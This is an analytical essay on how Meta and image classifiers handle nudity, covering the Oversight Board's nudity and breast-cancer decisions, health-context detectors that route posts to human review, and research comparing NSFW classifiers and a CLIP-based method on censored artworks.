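The decision's numerical evidence is weaker than its argument. Meta reversed 21% of the Instagram nudity removals that users appealed between April and June 2022, but users who appeal may have better cases than those who don't. The Oversight Board also cites research in which up to 22% of removals of images of women's bodies were apparently mistakes. That figure is a share of removals, so it can't show whether women lose a larger share of the images that the rules allow than men do.

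The Board recommended that Meta define "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" for the whole nudity policy that do not discriminate by sex or gender. It asked Meta to first conduct a human rights impact assessment involving a wide range of outside groups, and then plan for any harms identified. In two further recommendations, the Board asked Meta to explain the solicitation rule better and to align its internal guidance with the public text.

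Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, last updated in June 2023, classed the company's response to all three recommendations as "implementing in part". For the nudity policy, Meta promised "focused internal human rights due diligence" instead of the broader assessment. It said it had already updated the policy more than 13 times in five years, and that its efforts to distinguish medical, artistic and political nudity had produced the detail the Board found confusing. By June 2026, Meta had marked all three recommendations "complete", a status it also gives to partial implementation, but the nudity standard still depends on whether a nipple is female.

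### Whether the rule should depend on sex

Meta defends keeping the distinction largely because reviewers can't tell from a nude photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and may not be able to tell a young adult from a minor. Removing such photographs by default protects the victims in both situations. The Board also quotes survey evidence that 90% of victims of leaked images are women. Meta argued that allowing all nudity could severely harm privacy and dignity, and that women and gender non-conforming people might suffer most, including by being outed.

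The Board was divided. Some members wanted a nudity policy that ignores sex and gender. Others agreed in principle but were "deeply sceptical" that Meta could control intimate images without distinguishing by sex and gender. A third group argued that human rights law allows distinctions by sex if they are reasonable and objective and serve a legitimate aim, and that a neutral rule might cause other harms.

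The consent argument explains some of Meta's exceptions better than others. It supports treating paintings more leniently than photographs, since a painting is less likely to be a leaked private image. But a non-binary caption is weak evidence of consent, because whoever leaks a picture can also write the caption. The argument also doesn't explain a ban on simple cartoons of no particular person.

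Critics can also point to Meta's separate rules against non-consensual images and child exploitation, which the Board suggested strengthening. Warning labels and age limits are gentler alternatives to removal, but a label does little for a person whose private photograph is still online. Matching software can stop people from reposting a known intimate image, but it can't recognise one that nobody has reported before.

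The dispute therefore depends on two unknown numbers: how many abusive images the sex-based default stops that the other rules would miss, and how many legitimate posts it removes. Meta has based its argument on the first and the Board has based its argument on the second, but no count of either has been published. A neutral rule could also be restrictive. If Meta banned all nipples, it would treat the sexes equally in this respect but remove many more holiday photographs.

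### Who defines "sexually explicit"

Participants in a workshop by Queer in AI, a community organisation, took this argument further. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes how 16 queer attendees at the EurIPS 2025 conference examined four types of AI system. Four of the attendees discussed a model that removes "sexually explicit" images. They worked through its life cycle, from defining the problem to evaluation, and identified the definition as the most consequential stage. They were concerned about whose norms the definition encodes and whether users can find out.

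A classifier's false positive rate depends on the platform's rules. If a platform removes 60 of 100 bare-chested photographs by transgender women and its rules allow all 100, the false positive rate is 60%. If its rules ban all 100, the same removals include no false positives. A platform can therefore achieve a low false positive rate for a group by banning what the group posts.

The workshop is weak evidence about actual platforms. Groups had 30 minutes for their analysis, and participants came from a single conference and had technical backgrounds. They considered a type of system, and Pranav and colleagues state that this was not an audit of Meta's policies. They also acknowledge that the worksheets may have steered groups towards similar findings. One guiding question, about problem definition, was who had decided that the problem needed solving. The argument about definitions doesn't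 depend on the sample, but a discussion among four people can't establish how often definitions cause harm compared with, say, poor training data.

### Allowed, but not advertised or recommended

Meta's rules are stricter for advertisements than for ordinary posts. *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, the advertising version of the standard, bars nudity from advertisements "even where otherwise permitted". It allows female nipples in medical, health or breastfeeding contexts, but only if the advertisement targets adults. A charity could post a self-examination photograph for its followers with a label, but it couldn't pay to show the same photograph to 17-year-olds.

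Google's *Sexual content* restricts the advertisements that appear beside material such as sex tips or promotions for erectile dysfunction pills, but not beside educational material about sex, so classification can also affect a site's income. A page of advice on painful intercourse could arguably belong to either category.

Recommendations determine whether people who don't follow an account see its posts. Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content* describes stricter rules for recommending content than for allowing it on the platform. Instagram tells creators that it doesn't recommend sexually suggestive content, such as pictures of people in see-through clothing, and that repeatedly posting it can make a whole account temporarily ineligible for recommendation. An artist whose posts all comply with the nudity standard could still lose most chances of reaching new viewers.

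*Tips for Posting Art*, a guide from the artists' campaign Don't Delete Art, warns that even properly censored nudes are likely to lose reach on Meta's platforms because Meta's systems treat them as suggestive. The campaign bases this on artists' experience and does not compare these posts with similar ones. Since December 2022, Meta has offered professional accounts a tool that shows which of their posts are eligible, so artists could in principle collect better evidence.

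Teenagers see even less under Meta's default setting for them, which, as of May 2026, is modelled on film ratings for ages 13 and over. It hides near nudity and stops teenagers from following accounts that mainly share material unsuitable for their age. An artist who posts covered nudes could therefore lose their teenage followers entirely, including for posts that show no nudity.

Court cases could push platforms further in this direction. In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a young woman, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child exploitation in its messaging features. Shapiro (2026) warns in *Meta and YouTube’s recent losses in youth social media addiction cases* that such verdicts may erode creative expression online. The plaintiffs avoided Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms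 from liability for users' posts, by targeting design features such as autoplay and recommendations.

Nude art already has the least protection in recommendations, and a company that fears liability for what it recommends has a reason to leave out anything doubtful. The verdicts could therefore reduce the reach of nude art even if, as their supporters can argue, they concern how platforms deliver content and not whether artists may post it. This worry is plausible, but so far it is a prediction, and Shapiro gives no count of artworks that platforms restricted because of the verdicts.

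### Mistakes before and after a rule change

No platform appears to have published a count of wrongful removals before and after it changed a nudity exception, either overall or by group. Meta regularly reports how common adult nudity violations are and how much content it acts on, but those figures can't show how often reviewers or software missed a health or art exception.

The closest figure is in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, which says that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75% after the company began a campaign against over-enforcement in January 2025. The figure covers enforcement in general, and Meta changed several things at once, so it doesn't measure nudity exceptions specifically. Meta doesn't break it down by user group either.

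Two totals alone cannot show whether a rule change reduced mistakes, because the totals also depend on how reviewers label posts. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported a rise in the prevalence of adult nudity and attributed such rises largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples. A rule change affects the labels even more directly. To distinguish a drop in mistakes from a change in what counts as one, evaluators would have to label one fixed set of posts under both the old and the new wording, then compare what the platform did with each group's posts under each version.

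## Classifiers that detect health context and send posts to human review

A written exception helps a user only if the moderation system recognises that a post qualifies. Meta began trying to identify qualifying health posts automatically after its software removed a breast-cancer post in Brazil.

### The Brazilian post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for "Pink October", an international breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture had a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. The user added no caption, so only the image showed the post's purpose. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to identify nudity in photos removed the post without human involvement.

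The user appealed to Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) and then to the Board. Facebook restored the post only after the Board had selected the case, and admitted the mistake on 1 December in *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020). By then the campaign month was over. Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because the company and the user no longer disagreed. It also argued that the Board should judge the outcome, whether a machine or a person had produced it.

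The Board rejected both arguments and overturned the removal in January 2021. It objected to automated removal without human review because software with a limited ability to understand context removes too much. It added that such mistakes probably affect women most, since the rules treat male and female nipples differently. This inference is sensible, but it is based on the wording of the rules, not on measured error rates.

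Besides asking for human appeals and internal audits, the Board recommended that Facebook improve its detection of text laid over images, so that breast-cancer posts would not be wrongly flagged for review. The Board believed that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Facebook disagreed, writing in its February 2021 reply that its predictions already accounted for overlaid text. The reply, reproduced in Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2023), said the classifier had too few examples to learn from because Instagram had very few breast-cancer posts compared with prohibited nudity.

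The software needed better text recognition if it couldn't read the words, or more examples of allowed posts if it read them but gave them too little weight. No published test shows which problem it had, and Meta went on to work on both.

The reply also suggests how such a failure could go unnoticed. Meta typically lets software remove posts automatically once it is at least as accurate as human reviewers, but mistakes on rare content barely affect overall accuracy. If one in every thousand posts were about breast cancer and the software got all of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

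### Sending the post to a reviewer

Meta ruled out the simplest fix, exempting any post that mentions breast cancer, because it had seen people add "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" to prohibited posts to evade its systems.

Exempting every post that mentions breast cancer could let through about as many prohibited posts as genuine ones, even if few people abuse the exemption. Suppose software is about to remove 100,000 posts, of which 100 are genuine breast-cancer posts, and 90 of those mention the disease. If one in a thousand of the prohibited posts also mentions it, the exemption would leave up the 90 genuine posts and about 100 prohibited ones. Sending these posts to human reviewers instead would take about 190 reviews and could save the 90 without letting the prohibited ones through.

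Meta chose the second approach. As Facebook (2021) explained in a July progress report, it had already launched keyword-based improvements and was developing a model to predict whether a post was "not only nudity, but also related to a health context". It launched the model in the third quarter of that year, according to Meta (2021). In outline, the process works like this:

1. A nudity classifier gives a post a score high enough for automatic removal.
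2. Software reads any text on the image and checks it for signs that the post is about breast cancer.
3. The health-context model estimates whether the post is related to health as well as showing nudity.
4. If the signs of a health context are strong enough, the system puts the post in a reviewer's queue instead of removing it.
5. The reviewer decides whether the exception applies.

Extending the cost calculation that Bakalar and colleagues used for thresholds shows when a review is worthwhile. Let a wrongful removal cost 1 and a missed violation cost c, and let a review cost r. Assume for now that reviewers are always right. For a post with probability p of breaking the rules, removal has an expected cost of 1 − p, leaving it up costs c × p, and review costs r. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

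r / c < p < 1 − r

If r is 0.05, automatic removal makes sense only when the probability of a violation is above 95%. Suppose an image has a 98% chance of breaking the rules, judging by its nudity alone. The system should remove it. But if the image also shows signs of a health context, and these signs are 20 times as common in allowed posts as in prohibited ones, the odds of a violation fall from 49 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. That is below the threshold for automatic removal, but the risk is still too high to leave the post up unchecked, so it should go to a reviewer.

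Errors by the context detector do less harm when posts go to human review than under a blanket exemption. If the detector misclassifies a pornographic image as health advice, the platform carries out one unnecessary review, and the reviewer can still remove the image. This advantage depends on reviewers being available and usually right.

Meta's solution also differs slightly from the Board's request, which was to stop breast-cancer posts from being wrongly flagged for review. Meta instead prioritized preventing wrongful removal. Its software still flags health educators' posts, but a person reviews them before the company acts.

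### What the 2,500 and 1,000 posts show

The detectors had been running for more than a year and a half before Meta released any results. Meta (2023) acknowledged that it had previously lacked a system for measuring the effect of the Board's recommendations, and said it had shared its first such figure with the Board in April 2023. Two figures are now public.

| Detector | Period in 2023 | Additional posts sent to review |
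|---|---|---|
| Text detector | 25 February to 27 March | 2,500 |
| Health classifier for images | 21 March to 18 April | 1,000 |

In each case, Meta counted posts that it would previously have removed automatically. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) attributes the 2,500 posts to improvements in how Instagram identifies breast-cancer context from text. The Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* attributes the "additional 1,000" to a new classifier for image-based content.

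Later documents are less clear about this distinction. The Oversight Board's *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) gives a combined total of 3,500 posts over "30 days in 2023", although the two periods together span 53 days and overlap by a week. In its May 2025 decision on 15 breast-cancer posts, the Board credited the 1,000 to both detectors. The separate attributions are more convincing because they are earlier and more specific, and because the transparency report presents the 1,000 as additional to the 2,500.

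The Oversight Board's annual report (2024) describes 3,500 breast-cancer posts that the detectors prevented Meta from removing automatically. Reviewers could still have removed any of them, and some may have been prohibited posts with misleading captions. Meta has not published the number that reviewers allowed to stay up.

It also hasn't published the total number of automatic nudity removals or the number of eligible health posts that its software still removed. In its *2022 Annual Report*, the Board itself called the 2,500 "difficult to contextualize" without a denominator. Two invented scenarios, both compatible with Meta's figure, show how much is unknown:

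| | Strong detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to review | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Allowed posts that reviewers kept up | 2,250 | 500 |
| Allowed posts that software still removed | 250 | 4,500 |
| Share of these allowed posts saved | 90% | 10% |

Meta's numbers are evidence that the detectors changed the outcome for some posts, probably including many that deserved to stay up. We can't tell from them how much the false positive rate for health content fell. Neither period included October, when breast-cancer posts are likely to be most common and a wrongful removal especially harms a campaign.

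Meta also didn't break down the results by group. A breast-cancer detector might well narrow the gap between women and men, because the nudity rule bans female nipples. But it wouldn't help a woman whose lunch photograph a classifier mistakes for pornography, or a transgender man whose post about chest surgery doesn't resemble cancer advice. Results could also differ by language, since a text detector can protect only posts in languages it handles well. The Brazilian case raised this possibility, but Meta gave no separate results for Portuguese or any other language.

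### Health posts that Meta still removed

Meta continued to remove health posts after the detectors launched. The ovulation decision concerns two posts from March 2023, within the period of Meta's count of 2,500 diversions. One was a comment in a Facebook group that supports women in Pakistan with reproductive health conditions. The comment included a photo of four types of cervical mucus, each described in text on the image. The other was an Instagram video with a long educational caption in Spanish and more than 25,000 views. Meta's automated systems had flagged each post once. Meta removed both under its nudity and sexual activity policy, then restored them when the Board raised the cases.

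A detector that recognises only breast cancer would have missed both posts. However, Meta had described its predictive model as covering health contexts generally, with breast cancer as one example. The errors suggest that the model covered other health topics less well, although two posts are too few to measure the difference.

The self-examination cases, in which Meta removed posts years after users had uploaded them, raise a similar problem. The testicular cancer guide consisted of four screenshots with the title "How to check your balls (testicles)", so its purpose was written on the image. The breast self-examination video was an animation with instructions on when to see a doctor. The user who posted it wrote in her appeal that "if they were male breasts, nothing would have happened". The testicular case shows that Meta removes men's health posts too, but neither case can show whether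 men or women have more of them removed.

Both posts were on Facebook, but Meta reported its detector results for Instagram, so the detectors may have had a smaller role, or none, in checking the posts.

That explanation doesn't cover most of the 15 posts from October and November 2024, because nine of them were on Instagram. The 15 users came from 11 countries. Besides the illustrated guides and the images of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, four posts had photographs of visible nipples with captions about people's own experience of breast cancer. Many of the posts had hashtags such as #breastcancer or references to Pink October, which a text detector could have used to recognize the health context. Meta accepted in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that all 15 removals were errors.

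Neither Meta nor the Board disclosed whether software or a reviewer made each decision. The cause could have been a context detector that missed the signs, a system that gave them too little weight, or a reviewer who misapplied the rule, and each would need a different fix.

The 15 cases show that the problem persisted more than three years after the detectors launched. They don't give an error rate, because the Board selected them from appeals by users whose posts Meta had removed. They are also "summary decisions", which the Board issues only after Meta has admitted a mistake, so all 15 removals were certain to be found wrong.

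The Oversight Board says users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals of all kinds in 2022. Meta found that it had made the wrong decision in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted. The Board deliberately looks for difficult cases, so this 64% error rate can't be applied to all of Meta's decisions. Many users never appeal to the Board, so 15 may not be the total number of mistakes in autumn 2024. If Meta had checked 1,000 eligible breast-cancer posts and wrongly removed only those 15, its false positive rate would have been 1.5%, but the true numbers could be far higher or lower.

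Coda Story reports that Instagram also rejected scores of advertisements and posts from Complex Creatures, a breast-health company. The company opened its account in June 2022, almost a year after the detectors launched. Some of the rejections may have been correct under the stricter advertising rules, so they are weaker evidence of failed exceptions than the 15 posts.

### When the reviewer makes the mistake

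Human reviewers can still miss a post's context. The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) concerns two Instagram posts that Meta removed under a separate policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. In both cases, software flagged the post and sent it to a reviewer, as Meta's breast-cancer detectors do, and the reviewer wrongly decided that it broke the rules.

One of the posts was a set of images with advice on how to talk about other people's weight. The reviewer saw only the third image, which was the only one software had flagged, without the caption, the hashtags or the rest of the advice. The Board thought that even this image was clearly harmless. Showing reviewers a single image could also undermine the exception for nudity, because a reviewer who sees one photograph from a breast-cancer guide without the surrounding instructions has little more context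 than an image classifier.

The Board suggested that Meta prepare for awareness campaigns by keeping a calendar of them and adjusting enforcement. For example, Meta could monitor campaign hashtags and watch for sudden increases in wrongful removals. The Board's analysis of more than 18,000 Instagram posts about eating disorders found regular spikes during Eating Disorders Awareness Week. The Board also asked Meta to disclose what it already does during awareness campaigns. Meta answered none of the Board's 14 questions in the case.

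Adjusting for the time of year makes statistical sense. In the earlier example, a nude image with signs of a health context had a 71% chance of breaking the rules. If genuine health posts became five times as common in October while prohibited posts stayed constant, the chance for the same image would fall to about 33%. A system that ignores the date will overestimate the chance that health posts break the rules during the month when people post most of them.

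Staffing matters too, because every post sent to human review adds to reviewers' workload. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises a Guardian investigation in which unnamed Meta employees described "skeleton teams", some with only half to two thirds of their former staff. They also said that AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta disputed this, saying that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average. Even if that average is right, it doesn't show how well the systems handle health posts, which are too rare to affect it much.

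### Demanding more confidence before removal

A blunter remedy is to raise the score a post needs before software removes it automatically, whatever its subject. Posts that score between the old threshold and the new one go to a reviewer or stay up. The platform doesn't need to anticipate every allowed context, so a higher threshold could also protect artists and transgender users whose posts a health detector would miss.

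Raising the threshold helps only when the classifier is uncertain. The Brazilian post showed five uncovered nipples, so a good nudity classifier should have given it a high score. If that score was 0.99, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 would have changed nothing. The system would still have failed to apply the exception, even though the classifier had correctly detected nudity. A higher threshold should help more with drawings, covered breasts and ordinary photographs that a classifier mistakes for nudity.

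Meta's campaign against over-enforcement offers some evidence on more cautious automation. By August 2025, the campaign had cut weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. In the third quarter, Meta attributed continued progress to "more targeted deployment of automated systems".

A platform can cut its mistaken removals by 75% without becoming more accurate if it removes fewer posts. If it removes 1,000 posts a week and 200 of those removals are wrong, removing only 250 at the same accuracy would cut the mistakes to 50. Users would benefit because fewer allowed posts would be removed, but more prohibited material would stay up.

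Meta's reports show this trade-off. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta said that changes to reduce mistakes had increased the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, and that it had taken further measures in response. The evidence on nudity is less clear. Its estimated prevalence on Instagram rose again in the fourth quarter, to 0.09–0.11%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), but the company again attributed the rise to changes in labelling.

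For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported enforcement precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These were its first worldwide figures, and they cover all policies together, so they could hide much poorer results for nudity. If nudity made up 5% of all removals and half of those were wrong, overall precision would still be 90% as long as about 92% of the other removals were correct. Breast-cancer posts are a small fraction even of nudity removals, so Meta could wrongly remove most of them without visibly changing the average.

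Meta did not break down the precision figures by user group, and such a breakdown would not show each group's false positive rate.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during what Meta called "a very brief period". If false positives doubled for three days, the quarter's total would rise by about 3%, but a user whose awareness campaign fell on those days would face twice the usual risk of a false positive. The quarter included Pink October, but Meta did not give the bug's dates or name the policies it affected.

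## Teaching image classifiers to tell artistic nudity from pornography

Nude art has no keyword equivalent to the disease name that Meta's breast-cancer detectors could look for. ELLIS Alicante's *Art Censorship on Social Media* lists paintings by Rubens, Courbet's *The Origin of the World* and ancient Roman statues among the works Facebook has blocked. Another approach is to improve the image classifier. In 2024, Riccio and colleagues tested how well three public NSFW classifiers separate artistic nudes from pornography, then tried two ways to improve on them.

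### The censored artworks

The researchers assembled three collections of images:

- **Censored art:** 143 contemporary works showing nudity that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. Almost 80 artists had supplied them to the campaign Don't Delete Art. Photographs and photorealistic drawings make up 67% of the collection.
- **WikiArt:** 3,173 nudes from an online art collection, nearly half of them from 1900 to 1950.
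- **Pornography:** 3,043 images from 15 pornographic forums on Reddit. The researchers chose recent posts, which the classifiers were unlikely to have seen in training.

They treated all the art as safe, so every flag on an artwork counts as a false positive.

| Classifier | FPR, censored art | FPR, WikiArt | Recall, pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo's model) | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
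| Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble) | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

A more conventional test can hide this problem. *VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Yahoo's model on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images and measured 93% accuracy. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the model flagged about 8% of the neutral images. It flagged the censored art at nearly six times that rate.

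The rates for censored art probably overstate the problem for contemporary nudes in general. Platforms had already acted against every work in the collection, so it is likely to contain a higher proportion of difficult images. The WikiArt rates may understate the problem, because the classifiers' training data could have included some of WikiArt's better-known works.

Each classifier passed more than half of the works that platforms had censored. Riccio and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved over the years, or that platforms use stricter models or policies. Human reviewers may also have made some of the original decisions.

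### Gender and style

The researchers compared female and male nudes only for WikiArt, which has about four times as many images of women as of men.

| Classifier | FPR, women | FPR, men | Error gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 3.2 | 1.7 |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. OpenNSFW2 did not flag female nudes more often overall, but it flagged more than a third of each group, at nearly equal rates. Which group it flagged more often varied by period. It flagged 50.8% of female nudes and 42.0% of male ones in works from before 1800, but 45.5% of female nudes and 55.7% of male ones in works from 1800 to 1850.

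All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt images, and 75 of these (93%) showed at least one woman. That share is only somewhat higher than in the whole collection, where women appear in about four fifths of the images.

The differences between artists were larger. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova and 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. At the collection's average rate, each painter would have had one or two works flagged. Riccio and colleagues see this as evidence that some styles are more likely to be censored. Serebriakova's total is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the painters could come from pose or subject rather than style.

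The classifiers agreed on flagging 5 of the censored contemporary works and passing 55. The flagged works tended to place the body near the centre, with fewer objects and artistic elements around it, but were no more explicit than the others.

### Training the classifiers on art

The first remedy was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples from a particular task. The model keeps most of what it learned about images in general, so it needs fewer examples than a model trained from scratch.

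Riccio and colleagues set aside 145 WikiArt nudes and 145 pornographic images for testing. They divided the rest, about 3,000 nudes and 2,900 pornographic images, into five parts. They trained each classifier on four parts, used the fifth to check its progress, and repeated the process five times. For NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, they changed only the last layer of the network, so these classifiers extracted the same visual features as before but learned to weigh them differently. For Private Detector, they continued the training.

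All the censored artworks were in the test set, so the experiment checked whether a classifier trained on WikiArt could recognise a different kind of art.

Training mostly failed to teach the classifiers to tell artistic nudity from pornography. Their recall rose above 95% on both WikiArt and pornography, but the share of censored art they classified as safe settled at around 60%.

| Classifier | Censored art judged safe before | After fine-tuning |
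|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 57.9% |

Fine-tuning made Private Detector much worse at this task because the model was no longer generally permissive. It caught far more pornography but also flagged about twice as many of the censored works.

Riccio and colleagues infer that visual information alone may not be enough to tell artistic nudity from pornography. Three classifiers with different training histories separated WikiArt from pornography almost perfectly, yet all three misclassified about 40% of the censored art. If the pixels contained a reliable sign of artistic purpose, one might expect at least one classifier to have learned to detect it.

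Another possible explanation is that the classifiers learned to tell paintings from photographs, since WikiArt consists largely of paintings and online pornography largely of photographs. A classifier could score well on both by treating brushstrokes as a sign of art and photographic detail as a sign of pornography, but it would then fail on art photography. This shortcut can't fully explain the results, because a classifier that judged only by medium would have passed about a third of the censored works, and the fine-tuned ones passed nearly 60%. It could still account for many of the mistakes. Riccio and colleagues leave the comparison of error rates for photographs and paintings to future research.

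Testing this explanation would require a training set with many art photographs. The 143 censored works are too few to serve as both training and test data.

### Comparing a picture with ten phrases

The second remedy uses CLIP, the model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) describes its training on hundreds of millions of image–text pairs. Training brings each picture's numbers close to those of its own description and moves them away from those of other pictures' descriptions. This allows zero-shot classification, in which a developer sorts images into new categories by describing the categories in words, without supplying labelled examples.

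Riccio and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder converts the picture into a list of 640 numbers.
2. Its text encoder does the same for ten phrases. Five describe art, such as "nude portraiture" and "human form in art", and five describe pornography, such as "obscene nudity" and "adult material".
3. The software calculates how similar the picture's list is to each phrase's list.
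4. The phrases vote on the category, and those closer to the picture have more weight.

The measure in the third step is cosine similarity. For a picture x and a phrase t, it is

cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (|x| × |t|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The voting rule in the fourth step is a weighted version of "k nearest neighbours", which normally uses only the k closest examples. Here k equals the number of phrases, so the vote includes all of them.

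In an invented example with four phrases, a photograph gets these similarities:

| Phrase | Category | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nude portraiture | Art | 0.27 |
| Fine art nudity | Art | 0.26 |
| NSFW | Pornography | 0.28 |
| Porn | Pornography | 0.21 |

The closest single phrase is "NSFW", but the art phrases total 0.53 and the pornography phrases 0.49, so the method classifies the photograph as art. Using several phrases makes the result less dependent on one badly chosen label. Performance improved as the researchers added phrases. With all ten, the method classified 84.7% of the censored art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes as safe, and it flagged 82.8% of the pornography.

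The only text the method uses is a fixed list of category names, which it compares with the image. If the photographer in the example added the caption "Self-portrait after surgery, on show at the city gallery", none of the four similarities would change. The method would also give the same answer if a pornographic account posted the photograph. CLIP could convert a caption into numbers too, but Riccio and colleagues did not test this.

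This complicates their conclusion about pixels. CLIP received no more information about each post than the fine-tuned classifiers did, yet it passed far more of the censored art, so the pictures must contain useful signs that the other classifiers missed. CLIP's advantage probably comes from training on a huge variety of pictures paired with the words people use for them. Pixels may still be insufficient for the remaining cases.

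With only two categories, the model also mislabels other allowed nudity, such as a photograph of a breast examination, as either art or pornography. A developer could add phrases such as "medical illustration" without retraining the model, but would need to test whether they worked.

### What the improvement costs

CLIP had the lowest false positive rate on the censored art, but it missed much more pornography than two of the original classifiers did.

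| Classifier | Censored art wrongly flagged | Pornography missed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 4.2% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 5.3% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 27.8% |

CLIP does better than Private Detector on both measures, but the difference on censored art is only about nine works, which could easily be chance. Compared with NudeNet, CLIP censors less art but misses more pornography. If a platform received 1,000 nude artworks and 1,000 pornographic images, and the rates in the table applied, CLIP would wrongly flag 194 fewer artworks than NudeNet and let through 130 more pornographic images. If the platform received 10,000 pornographic images instead, CLIP would let through 1,300 more. Switching from NudeNet to CLIP would then be worthwhile only if wrongly flagging an artwork were at least 6.7 times as bad as missing a pornographic image.

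Even this may be too favourable, because the censored works are probably harder to classify than average. On WikiArt, the same switch would save only 59 of every 1,000 artworks.

A platform might limit the harm from classification errors by following Meta's approach to health posts. When NudeNet flags a picture and CLIP classifies it as art, the system could send it to a reviewer instead of clearing it. Riccio and colleagues did not test this combination.

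None of the pornography that CLIP missed showed intercourse. Most of it showed women in refined poses and lighting, which suggests that CLIP responds to the conventions of art photography. Pornographers can copy those conventions, and artists who prefer harsh light and awkward poses may get less protection from an exception for art.

Riccio and colleagues suggest asking art experts to choose better phrases, including ones about pose and lighting. This would let the experts influence the classifier directly, but CLIP may not recognise the distinctions they care about. *WP-CLIP* (2025) tested whether CLIP could identify the principles that the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin used to describe style, and found that it did not without further training on annotated artworks.

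*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared CLIP, NudeNet and other detectors with human judgements to choose a tool for checking the output of image generators. It found CLIP's accuracy unsatisfactory and chose a model that answers questions about a picture. The task covered violence and horror as well as nudity, so the result doesn't show how CLIP would compare with the other tools on nude art alone.

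*Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence* (Riccio, 2025) reports the 2024 experiments again with the same classifiers and figures. No later study appears to have repeated the test on the censored works, which are not publicly available.

### Women's and men's nudes after the change

Neither the 2024 paper nor its appendix reports results by gender after fine-tuning or the switch to CLIP. The fall in false positives is therefore evidence of fewer errors on art, but not of more equal treatment by gender.

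The WikiArt figures put a rough limit on the remaining gap. CLIP wrongly flagged 2.1% of these works. If women appeared in four fifths of them and every mistake involved a woman, the false positive rate would be about 2.6% for women and zero for men, a slightly smaller gap than NudeNet's 2.8 points. If every mistake involved a man instead, the rate for men would be about 10.5%, a much larger gap in the opposite direction.

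Such a reversal is plausible. *Architecture Matters*, by Zawadzka and Głomb, tested several vision-language models on ordinary photographs and found that two were stricter with images of men. There is no gender breakdown for the censored art, even before the change.

### Whether all art is safe

The false positive rates also depend on the assumption that classifiers should never flag art. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption simplifies a dispute among philosophers and art historians. Riccio describes the dispute in more detail.

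Some philosophers hold that nothing can be both art and pornography. Jerrold Levinson considers "pornographic art" a contradiction in terms, because art is for appreciation and pornography is for consumption. Christy Mag Uidhir argues that the two have incompatible kinds of purpose. Pornography aims to arouse and succeeds however it does so, while art succeeds only if it achieves its purpose in a particular manner. For example, a painting meant to convey grief through its composition has not succeeded if viewers feel sad only because they read the label.

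Mimi Vasilaki replies that one work can serve several purposes at once, citing Jeff Koons's *Red Butts*, in which the artist tries to blur the line between art and pornography. This reply seems strong, because even if Mag Uidhir's argument shows that arousing viewers and achieving an artistic purpose are different aims, an artist can have both. Hans Maes adds that the traditional contrasts, such as contemplation versus arousal or original versus formulaic, separate only typical cases.

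Riccio and colleagues used these contrasts to justify treating all art as safe. Most of the 14 censored artists interviewed for *Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024) also saw their work as clearly different from pornography. Treating all art as safe is reasonable for typical nudes, but it makes the hard cases safe by definition. *Large image datasets* (2020) found one such case in ImageNet, a large image collection that developers used to train OpenNSFW2's underlying network. It was a bondage photograph by Nobuyoshi Araki, filed under "kimono", that showed exposed genitals and, in the paper's assessment, straddled the line between eroticism and pornography.

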